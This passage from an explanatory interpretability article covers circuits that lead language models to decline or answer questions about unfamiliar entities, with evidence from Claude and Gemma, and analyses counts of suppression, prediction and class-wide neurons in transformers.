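| Batkin, with K raised to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Guesses a sport |
| Jordan, with K lowered to 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Declines |
| Jordan, with N raised to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Answers |

K inhibits C directly, by subtracting from it, and indirectly, by turning off N, which would otherwise excite C. Raising N for Jordan has no effect in the last row because the direct inhibition from K is still strong enough to cancel N's excitation of C.

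Other inputs could also excite C. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a prompt that leads a Claude model to answer as a preschool child. This role increased the activation of "I don't know" features, even though the model would normally know the answer. If these features work like C, a strong enough reason to claim ignorance can overcome the inhibition from a known answer. With K at 1, an extra input of 2 would raise C from 0 to 1.

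### What happened when researchers changed the features

Lindsey and colleagues tested their account by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they raised the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they lowered the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

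The change in the model's answer is better evidence for the graph than any accompanying change in the "can't answer" features. The researchers hold features at chosen values up to a certain layer, and within those layers the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the graph. The answer could have contradicted the graph, but it mostly changed as predicted.

In one test, raising the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline. The researchers hadn't expected this, but it fits the circuit if the "known entity" features also inhibit the "can't answer" features directly, as in the last row of the table. Even then, raising N far enough should make the model decline, as it does in the invented circuit, where N = 4 gives C = 3. So the real connection from "unknown name" to "can't answer" is probably weak, or something missing from the graph counteracts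 it.

More generally, the interventions had interesting effects only at strengths that were high relative to the features' activations on the original prompts. The researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Another possibility is that a large change affects the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. A better test would copy the activations of the "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt into the Batkin prompt, and vice versa. If the account is complete, these values should be enough to reverse the model's decision.

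The evidence that the "known entity" features are a union is also incomplete. Features for Michael Jordan excite them, and several of them also fire on a prompt about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, so they aren't specific to one person. But two names are weak evidence of how many names the features cover, and the features might instead respond to one "familiar" direction that all well-known names share.

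### The paper that Karpathy didn't write

When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a famous paper in Karpathy's field, deep learning, but he didn't co-write it. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, the model answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

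The Batson prompt worked like the Batkin one. "Can't answer" features were active, two features for unknown names excited them, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. Raising the "known answer" features made the model invent a paper.

On the Karpathy prompt, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. The name was familiar enough to turn off the default, even though the model didn't have the answer. In the invented circuit, K = 0.5 gives N = 0.5 and C = 1. The logit of "I" is 2, so a plausible title with a logit of 3 ranks higher.

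When the researchers strongly inhibited the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. The familiar name therefore probably contributed to the error. It is less clear how much it contributed, because pushing the features below zero would overstate their ordinary role.

The circuit explains why the model tried to answer, but not why it gave the wrong title, which presumably came from an association between Karpathy and deep learning. We also can't tell from one example how many hallucinations start this way. A model could instead give a wrong answer because it learned a fact incorrectly, in which case a "known answer" feature would fire strongly and recognition would not have failed.

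Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about calling the mechanism self-knowledge. The features might carry information about what the model knows, or they might just reflect a guess that it will have answers about famous people. The Karpathy case fits the second description, because recognising his name was a poor indicator of whether the model could name one of his papers.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

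Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature in public SAEs by the share of known entities it fired on minus the share of unknown ones, and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities.

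To find a general feature, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. This is a good way to look for a union, because a feature can't score well if it covers players but misses songs. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature they chose fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" one fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that worked across all four types were in the middle layers, while earlier ones were more specialised. A union would produce this order, but the researchers didn't trace connections from the specialised features to the general ones.

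They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature's vector made the model decline to answer almost every time. Adding the "known" feature's vector reduced refusals only slightly, but it did make the model invent facts about a non-existent player. When they edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. They found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

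The researchers used SAEs trained on the base model, which had not yet learned to decline as an assistant. So the distinction between known and unknown names existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning probably connected it to refusal. The evidence for this order is stronger than for the "harmful request" features, because here the researchers measured the distinction in the base model itself.

Ferrando and colleagues also found inhibition that acts through attention. Some attention heads move facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. Adding the "unknown" feature's vector reduced these heads' attention to the entity, even when the entity was well known, and adding the "known" feature's vector increased it. An unfamiliar name might therefore make the model both less able to retrieve an answer and more likely to decline. The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't have shown this effect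 because they hold attention patterns fixed.

The Gemma study didn't test the central connection in the Claude circuit, from "known" features to the ones that promote declining. In Gemma, the "known" feature is in layer 13 and the "unknown" one is in layer 15, so the first could inhibit the second. But two features can fire on opposite kinds of names without being connected.

The "known" label also applies to the entity, not the question. A person still counts as known if the model gets two facts about them right and several others wrong, which is roughly Karpathy's situation. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked separately for features that differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out questions the model declined. The best one in Gemma 2B IT, an earlier chat model, activates on text such as a report that a fire's cause "remains under investigation". It separated right from wrong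 answers with an AUROC of 0.73, meaning a 73% probability of ranking a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other, where chance is 50%. A model can therefore contain some information about an upcoming error and still answer.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers more evidence that this information is distinct from refusal. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, a Llama model declined 62.9% of questions and a Qwen model declined 1.7%. Llama's activations predicted failures, including refusals, 24.9 percentage points better than the prompt text did. Leaving out the refusals reduced this advantage only to 20.8 points, so most of it came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones among the questions Llama attempted.

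### Does the model use these features?

The same question applies to the strengths used in the Gemma experiments as to those used in Claude. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated Ferrando and colleagues' test on 400 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature's vector raised the share that Gemma declined from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then changed the feature only at the last token of the entity's name and compared two strengths.

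| Value of the "unknown" feature | Change in the share of questions declined |
|---|---|
| Near the top of its natural range | +1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |
| The level reached by the published steering | +12.0 points |

The feature can change the model's behaviour, but it has little or no effect at the values it normally takes. Part of the difference between 12 points and the original 46 arises because the published method also edits the tokens after the name. The number of tokens edited can't explain the gap between the two rows, since the same token was edited in both.

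Che and Li also swapped feature values between 148 matched pairs of questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma declined 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the "unknown" feature's value into the question about the known entity reproduced 12% of this difference, and copying the "known" feature's value into the question about the unknown entity reproduced 5%. Removing the "unknown" feature's contribution from the question about the unknown entity eliminated 7% of the difference, and removing the "known" feature's contribution from the question about the known entity eliminated 20%. None of these effects was clearly different from zero.

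This seriously challenges the claim that either feature controls refusal in Gemma. It is weaker evidence against the Claude circuit, because Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features. If a dictionary splits familiarity across many features, swapping one of them will have little effect even if the model relies on the whole group.

To check for this, Che and Li replaced the single features with one direction, the difference between the model's average activations on known and unknown entities. The result depended on the model:

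| Model | Difference reproduced by copying the "unknown" value in | Difference eliminated by copying the "known" value in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

Llama behaves roughly like the OR gates in Chen and colleagues' patching experiments, while Gemma is closer to an AND gate. Che and Li point out that later layers may be compensating for the edit, which would make the 7% too low. Either way, familiarity affects refusal at natural values in both models, so the weak results for single features don't mean the idea is wrong.

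A related 2026 study found that detecting invented entities and steering refusal can depend on separate directions. Another study from that year tried to replicate the work in Qwen and found that steering one feature didn't improve calibration, while removing several features increased hallucination.

### Models that answer by default

In other models, familiarity with a name is more clearly separate from declining to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models on questions about Polish people and cities, some of them invented. In all four model families, a simple classifier could separate real names from invented ones using activations at the end of the question. Among the largest model from each family, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B each gave 1,600 answers with no refusals.

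Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. If it has a default like Claude's, the default depends on the kind of question. A feature for questions about people might excite refusal much as the "unknown name" features do in Claude.

Brzezinka then added a direction for familiarity to Gemma-4-12B's residual stream at one layer. Pushing well-known athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%, and pushing unknown and invented athletes towards "familiar" reduced refusals from 73% to zero. The vectors that produced these results were about 39% and 13% as long as the residual stream vector, far shorter than in the earlier Gemma work. But Brzezinka added them at every position, and acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that the model's own familiarity signal contributes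 to the decision to refuse.

The same study casts some doubt on the idea that a half-familiar name partly inhibits refusal, because the clearest evidence for degrees of familiarity comes from models that never decline to answer. In those models, Bielik and PLLuM, which had extra training on Polish, the familiarity score generally rose with a name's popularity, while in Gemma-4-12B it hardly changed.

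Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe almost the reverse of Claude's default. For ten models, they subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest logit among all other tokens. They then divided this margin among the attention heads and MLP layers. Contributions toward answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. Contributions toward abstaining came later and were often too small to outweigh them. On average, the margin still favored answering for 27% of unanswerable questions.

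The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The margin is the difference between the logits of an answer and an abstention, so a component can increase it by raising the first or lowering the second. A component that kept an apology from starting, as the "known answer" features do, could therefore count as promoting an answer. The margin also measures only direct effects on the logits, so it can miss one feature inhibiting another in an earlier layer.

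The questions also differed, since Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer, passages that didn't contain the answer, and problems with a necessary document removed. Recognizing a name is little help in judging whether such questions can be answered. Claude's inhibitors may be specific to names and well-known facts, and Claude might show late, weak abstention on a question about a missing document. Running both kinds of question through one model and tracing the "can't answer" features on each would show whether the default is as general as Lindsey and colleagues suggest.

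## How common suppression and aggregation are

Researchers found most of the known features by closely studying one behaviour at a time, such as declining a question or completing a sentence about names. These studies show what models can do, but not how often they do it. For suppression, several groups have classified every neuron in a model, but the results depend heavily on how they define the types. In the language model OLMo-7B, 410 neurons suppress tokens under one scheme, and 13,330 remove some of what they read from the residual stream under another. Only one neuron meets both definitions. No comparable count for aggregation seems to exist for any language model.

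### Why negative weights are a poor count

The simplest measure of suppression, counting negative weights, is unreliable. Half of the learned weights in a typical deep network are negative, according to Hamblin and colleagues, but networks usually start training with random weights centred on zero, so about half are negative before the network has learned anything.

The count is also weak evidence of what a unit is for. If a typical unit in a 1,000-class image classifier has negative connections to half of the class scores, it lowers about 500 scores whenever it fires. Almost every unit would then count as inhibitory, including a whisker detector whose main use is to raise the scores of cats.

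Counting connections in a circuit has a similar problem. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, extracted one circuit for each of 1,000 image categories from AlexNet, an early image classifier. They removed unimportant connections, treating positive and negative ones separately to keep excitation and inhibition in balance. The circuits used 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the whole. They also improved on earlier circuits, which suggests that keeping negative connections helps, although the researchers changed how they divided the pruning among layers too. Because the method imposes the balance, we can't use these circuits to estimate how much inhibition a category needs.

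### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

A better approach is to look at the whole pattern of a neuron's effects on the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues took the cosine similarity c_t between a neuron's output vector and the unembedding vector of each token t, then described the shape of the resulting distribution. With N tokens, a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ:

variance = σ² = (1/N) Σ (c_t − μ)²

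skew = (1/N) Σ ((c_t − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = (1/N) Σ ((c_t − μ) / σ)⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens are very far from the rest (a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3). Skew shows which side those tokens are on. Three invented neurons, in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, show how the scheme works:

| Effect of the neuron | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 | Prediction |
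| Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 | Suppression |
| Raises 500 tokens by 1 and lowers 500 by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition |

In one GPT-2 model, the researchers found a prediction neuron for numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and a suppression neuron for tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. An example of a partition neuron is the one described earlier, which separates tokens with a leading space from those without one.

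All three formulas subtract the mean, so the scheme has the baseline that a definition of inhibition needs. But it covers far fewer neurons than the definition of an inhibitory feature. A neuron that lowers 10 tokens by 1 and raises 10 others by 1 has a skew of zero, so it is neither a prediction nor a suppression neuron. For this reason, the scheme could miss the "school" neuron in OPT, which lowers "school" and raises "district".

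The counts also depend on the cutoffs. In one analysis of the last four layers, Gurnee and colleagues included neurons with a kurtosis above 10. When Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to OLMo-7B, they required a kurtosis at least about 231 above that of a normal distribution. A neuron that lowers some tokens' logits equally and leaves the rest unchanged can affect up to about 8% of the vocabulary under the first cutoff, but only about 0.4% under the second. Gerstner and Schütze also fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance, so that number doesn't show how common these neurons are.

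### Enrichment and depletion neurons

Gerstner and Schütze also developed their own scheme, which compares what a neuron reads with what it writes. For a neuron with a single read vector k and an output vector v, the measure is

cos(k, v) = (k · v) / (|k| |v|)

If the cosine similarity between the direction a neuron detects and the direction it writes is near 1, the neuron adds more of the detected direction, which the paper calls enrichment. If the similarity is near −1, the neuron removes some of that direction, which the paper calls depletion. If it is near 0, the neuron writes something unrelated to what it detected.

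A gated neuron has a gate vector g and a second input vector w, so there are two comparisons to make. The sign of cos(w, v) separates enrichment from depletion. The size of cos(g, v) shows whether the gate reads the same direction or a different one, which then acts as a condition. Gerstner and Schütze counted a cosine as large if it was beyond 0.5 in either direction. Adding up the subtypes in their results for OLMo-7B gives these totals:

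| Type | cos(w, v) | cos(g, v) | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Large | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Small | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Large | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Small | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Small | Large | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Small | Small | 192,377 | 54.6% |

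By this count, neurons that strengthen what they read outnumber those that remove it by about nine to one. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the cutoff of 0.5 is far beyond chance. But the cutoff doesn't mark a natural boundary. In plots of individual neurons, many of those in the "orthogonal output" class belonged to clusters centred above or below zero, so a lower cutoff would move many of them into other classes.

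Classifying neurons only by the sign of cos(w, v), without a cutoff, can give very different results. Oh and colleagues did so in their 405-million-parameter models and found that 83% of neurons wrote against what they read. The cutoff can't explain the whole difference, and the models must also differ, because the median of cos(w, v) was positive in the early-middle layers of all 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze studied.

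Weight-based counts also include neurons that may never fire, because classifying by weights alone gives a neuron a type whether or not it activates. Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on 20 million tokens of varied text.

### Two counts of the same model

Gerstner and Schütze compared the two schemes neuron by neuron in OLMo-7B. The vocabulary scheme, including its small classes for entropy neurons and for neurons that turn attention heads off, labelled 2,735 of the 352,256 neurons, or 0.8%. Of these, 1,319 were prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons and 1,000 partition neurons.

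The researchers found almost no overlap between depletion neurons and suppression neurons, although both take something away. Of the 243 standard depletion neurons, whose gate and second input vectors lie along roughly the same line, 73 were prediction neurons, 51 were partition neurons and none were suppression neurons. Across all the depletion classes, including conditional ones, there were 274 prediction neurons and one suppression neuron.

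A depletion neuron can raise a token's logit when the residual stream points away from that token. Suppose earlier layers have left a component of −3 along the unembedding vector of "again". A depletion neuron that reads this component and adds 1 leaves −2. This removes a third of the component and raises the logit of "again".

When the residual stream points away from "again", one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B pushes it back toward the word, sometimes on texts with no obvious connection to it. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that unrelated concepts happen to overlap with the direction against "again", and that the neuron corrects this error. On other texts, the neuron lowers "again", often at punctuation marks followed by "meanwhile" or "instead", perhaps to keep the model from predicting a similar word. It counts as a prediction neuron in the vocabulary scheme, although it both raises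 and lowers the same token.

Suppression neurons rarely remove what they read. 409 of the 410 were in the "orthogonal output" or "proportional change" classes. For example, a neuron could read that a sentence is about to end and lower the logit of an opening parenthesis, even if the stream contained nothing about parentheses. Removing a feature from the stream and suppressing a token are therefore different operations, and a count of one can't be used as a count of the other.

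The split between 1,319 and 410 is uncertain. OLMo-7B's neurons are gated, so whether one raises or lowers its tokens also depends on the sign of its activation. The researchers guessed the usual sign from whether the gate and second input vectors point the same way. They say this guess isn't very trustworthy. In most neurons the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the guess is close to arbitrary. The combined total of 1,729 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the sign.

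### Suppression in the last layers

The schemes differ less on where each type of neuron occurs. Gurnee and colleagues examined five versions of GPT-2-medium, each trained from different random starting weights. Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle layer onwards, and suppression neurons suddenly became much more numerous at the very end. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. Tied embeddings can't be the cause of this pattern, because Pythia models don't have them.

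Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the same scheme to 11 models (four GPT-2, four Pythia and three Microsoft Phi). The number of prediction neurons peaked around 85% of the way through the layers. In every model, suppression neurons were densest in the final layers, where they outnumbered prediction neurons.

The Phi models had by far the highest densities, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer. Lad and colleagues put this at five to eight times the density in GPT-2 and three to seven times the density in Pythia. If these ratios apply to suppression neurons alone, about 3% to 5% of neurons per layer suppress tokens in GPT-2 and about 4% to 8% in Pythia. Even if all 410 of OLMo-7B's suppression neurons were in one layer, they would make up less than 4% of it. But Gerstner and Schütze's cutoff was so strict that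 this doesn't show OLMo suppresses less.

The extra suppression doesn't always make the model more certain. Lad and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer and calculated the entropy of the resulting prediction. In some models, including some Pythia models, entropy rose in the final layers. Suppression can raise or lower entropy, depending on which token it suppresses. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83. Lowering the leading token's logit by 1 raises the entropy to 1.02, while lowering the second token's logit by 1 reduces it to 0.67. Suppression neurons could therefore be removing wrong candidates in one text and reducing overconfidence in another. Other components also act in the final layers, so suppression neurons may not have caused the rise in entropy.

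In GPT-2-medium, suppression neurons were much more active when the next token was in the set they suppressed, such as years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain. Prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens might then act as an ensemble, whose combined estimate is better calibrated because the neurons' errors are partly independent.

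Lad and colleagues tested part of this idea with the ending "-ing". They recorded the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons one position before the final token, and trained classifiers to tell whether that token would be "ing". Suppression neurons gave the best single-neuron classifiers, and combinations of neurons did better than any neuron alone. Some combinations beat the model's own accuracy, but that comparison isn't very informative because the classifiers were trained to make one yes-or-no choice, while the model has to choose from its entire vocabulary. The results show that suppression neurons carry information about "-ing", but they don't show that the model combines them in this way.

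Suppression neurons that target a small set of tokens are concentrated in late layers, but other kinds of suppression occur earlier. OPT's token-detecting neurons, over 80% of which write against the tokens that activate them, are in the lower half of the network. Gerstner and Schütze report that neurons that write against what they read are also mostly in early layers in GPT-2, while depletion appears mostly in later layers in the 12 gated models. They think this reflects a difference between gated and ungated models, which is plausible, but the models also differ in age, size and training data.

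### Do MLP layers work mainly by promotion?

In an earlier study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) concluded that suppression plays only a small part in building predictions. They ran 2,000 texts through each of two models, a 24-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, and kept the 10 neurons in every MLP layer that wrote the longest vectors. They scored each neuron's effect on a token by its direct logit effect without the normalisation divisor. They looked at events in which an MLP layer moves a token into first place and it stays there to the end, and at events in which the leading token loses its place.

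| Model and event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, token takes first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Wikipedia model, token takes first place | 1.2 | Under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia model, token loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

A token can lose first place because neurons push it down or because they push another token up. The mean in the second row is close to zero. It should be clearly negative if neurons usually pushed the leading token down, so tokens in GPT-2 seem to lose first place mainly because others overtake them. The positive mean in the first row is weaker evidence, since a token that an MLP layer moves into first place must usually have received a larger push than its rivals. In the Wikipedia model, the 10 neurons together barely change the winning token's score, and the evidence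 for promotion depends on the highest score being larger in magnitude than the lowest.

The lowest scores also show that neurons often strongly suppress even the token that wins. In GPT-2, one of the 10 neurons typically pushed the winning token down by 4.9 while another pushed it up by 8.5. The study measured only one token per event, so it couldn't show how many competing tokens the same neurons suppressed.

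Geva and colleagues themselves found an exception in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of the Wikipedia model, where some neurons pushed the leading token down very strongly. Less than 2% of the neurons produced the most extreme scores. Some of these neurons, in the upper layers, promote rare tokens, and the researchers think they might leave the order of the top tokens unchanged once the model's answer is fixed. Their events of the first kind excluded the last layer, where suppression neurons are densest.

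They also tried to use promotion to control GPT-2. They gave it prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and held the activations of 10 neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" at a high value. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Raising the logits of polite words takes probability from toxic ones in any model with a softmax, so this result doesn't show that the model normally works by promotion.

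Later neuron counts qualify this claim more than they overturn it, because they give each neuron the same weight, however often it fires. Suppose a layer has ten suppression neurons that each fire on one token in a thousand, and one prediction neuron that fires on half of all tokens. The suppression neurons are ten times as numerous, but the prediction neuron fires 50 times as often as all of them together. Geva and colleagues measured activity on real text, and their evidence that a leading token usually loses its place because another token overtakes it still stands for GPT-2. It doesn't extend to the final layers, where Gurnee and colleagues argue that MLPs build predictions by both promoting and suppressing tokens. McGrath and colleagues' finding that late MLP layers often lower the leading token's score supports this.

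### Class-wide neurons in language models

Aggregation is harder to count because calling a neuron a union requires evidence about its inputs as well as when it fires. The closest to a full count comes from the eight-layer Othello model, where 610 neurons, about 4% of the total, detected groups of patterns that make the same move legal. Othello has a complete list of patterns to check against, which language lacks.

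Some studies of language models have counted neurons that respond to a class of tokens. Voita and colleagues found that no layer of the largest OPT model has neurons detecting more than about 1,500 tokens, but each layer detects mostly new ones, so the model's 5,351 token-detecting neurons together cover more than 10,000. In GPT-2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, which fire most strongly on a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons in the same model fire on places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Any of these could be a union, but the researchers didn't trace what activates them.

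Geva and colleagues sampled output vectors and had annotators look for themes among the 30 tokens each vector raised most. The annotators linked 55% of these tokens to a theme in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors. One vector, for example, promoted drinks and food. This shows that neurons often raise a whole class of tokens, but a neuron can raise "coffee", "tea" and "soda" together without having separate detectors for them.

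### Neurons for arithmetic

The highest published share of class-wide neurons comes from a study of arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", focusing on Llama3-8B, where each number up to 1,000 is a single token. Replacing activations with those from other prompts showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers to the final position and that MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of this behaviour.

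Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one fires on subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to one of the two numbers in the problem, and often write information for later layers to use instead of raising the logits of answers directly. For "226 − 68", several such neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and the researchers think the correct answer gets the highest logit because these effects add up. They call this collection of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

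To classify the neurons, they listed rule types based on patterns they had seen. They compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that a rule should cover, and counted a match when the overlap was above 0.6. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule.

The 91% applies only to the 3,200 neurons that matter most for one operation. These are 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, so the matches make up about 1.4%. The other neurons might follow rules too, or they might be unreadable. The researchers also based the list of rules on what they had already seen, and a neuron needed to match only one rule. The same test on randomly chosen neurons would show how many matches to expect by chance.

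The rules cover many cases. With numbers from 0 to 1,000, about 26,000 subtractions have an answer between 150 and 180. But a neuron doesn't need a detector for each subtraction, or even for each answer. Suppose the residual stream contains the difference d between the two numbers as a single quantity. A gated neuron could then compute

Swish(d − 150) × (180 − d)

This is 225 when d is 165, and almost zero when d is 100. When d is 200 it is −1,000, so the neuron lowers the logits of the numbers between 150 and 180, which is useful because those answers are wrong. This invented neuron responds to a whole class of numbers without combining features for individual cases. The real neuron might instead combine features for particular pairs of numbers, as the features for sums ending in 5 do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikankin and colleagues show that neurons that respond to a whole class are important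 in arithmetic, but they don't show that these neurons are unions.

### OR gates in circuits

Chen and colleagues came closer to counting the OR operation itself. They labelled the connections in GPT-2 small's circuits as AND, OR or ADDER for three tasks: completing sentences about names, choosing an end year later than a start year, and matching a pronoun such as "themselves" to its subject. A greedy circuit search found nearly equal numbers of all three types, but searches based on gradients or learned masks found far fewer OR connections.

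Part of the greedy result may follow from the method. The AND and OR labels go to connections that only noising or only denoising finds. If each search returns 100 connections and they share 60, each label gets 40, regardless of the model. Chen and colleagues kept the two searches at about the same size because unequal sizes produce wrong labels. The proportions they report come from a search that combines both methods, so the AND and OR shares don't have to be equal, but we should expect them to be similar.

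The other searches found few OR gates because their methods favor connections that individually have a large effect, and connections into an OR gate share their effect. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates, which contributed about equally. Even a perfect count of OR gates would be weak evidence of how often a model groups different cases into a category, because the OR gates in the name task mostly joined backups, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

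### Circuits that researchers could read

The remaining evidence for language models consists of individual cases, and researchers are more likely to publish a circuit if they can understand it. A union of seven weekday detectors is easier to describe than a feature that depends a little on 400 others. Suppose that 20 of 100 circuits contain a union, and that researchers can explain 80% of those but only 10% of the rest. They would then publish 16 circuits with unions and 8 without, so two-thirds of the published circuits would contain a union, compared with a fifth of all circuits.

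The size of this bias is unknown, but it could be large. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gurnee and colleagues chose to interpret neurons that fire on the same texts in separately trained models, partly because they expected these to be easier to understand. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2-medium model passed their cutoff.

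Other biases work in the opposite direction. Noising often misses one of the inputs to an OR gate, and attribution graphs omit features that inhibition has turned off completely. Published circuits may therefore make neat categories look more common, and redundancy and inhibition less common, than they are in the whole model.

A random sample would avoid the first problem. Researchers could draw 300 active features from a dictionary, test whether each combines separate detectors, and report every result, including those for features they can't interpret. If 30 of them were unions, the share among the dictionary's active features would probably be between 7% and 13%. The tests would still miss some unions, and the estimate would apply only to that dictionary, since a larger one might split the same categories into narrower features.
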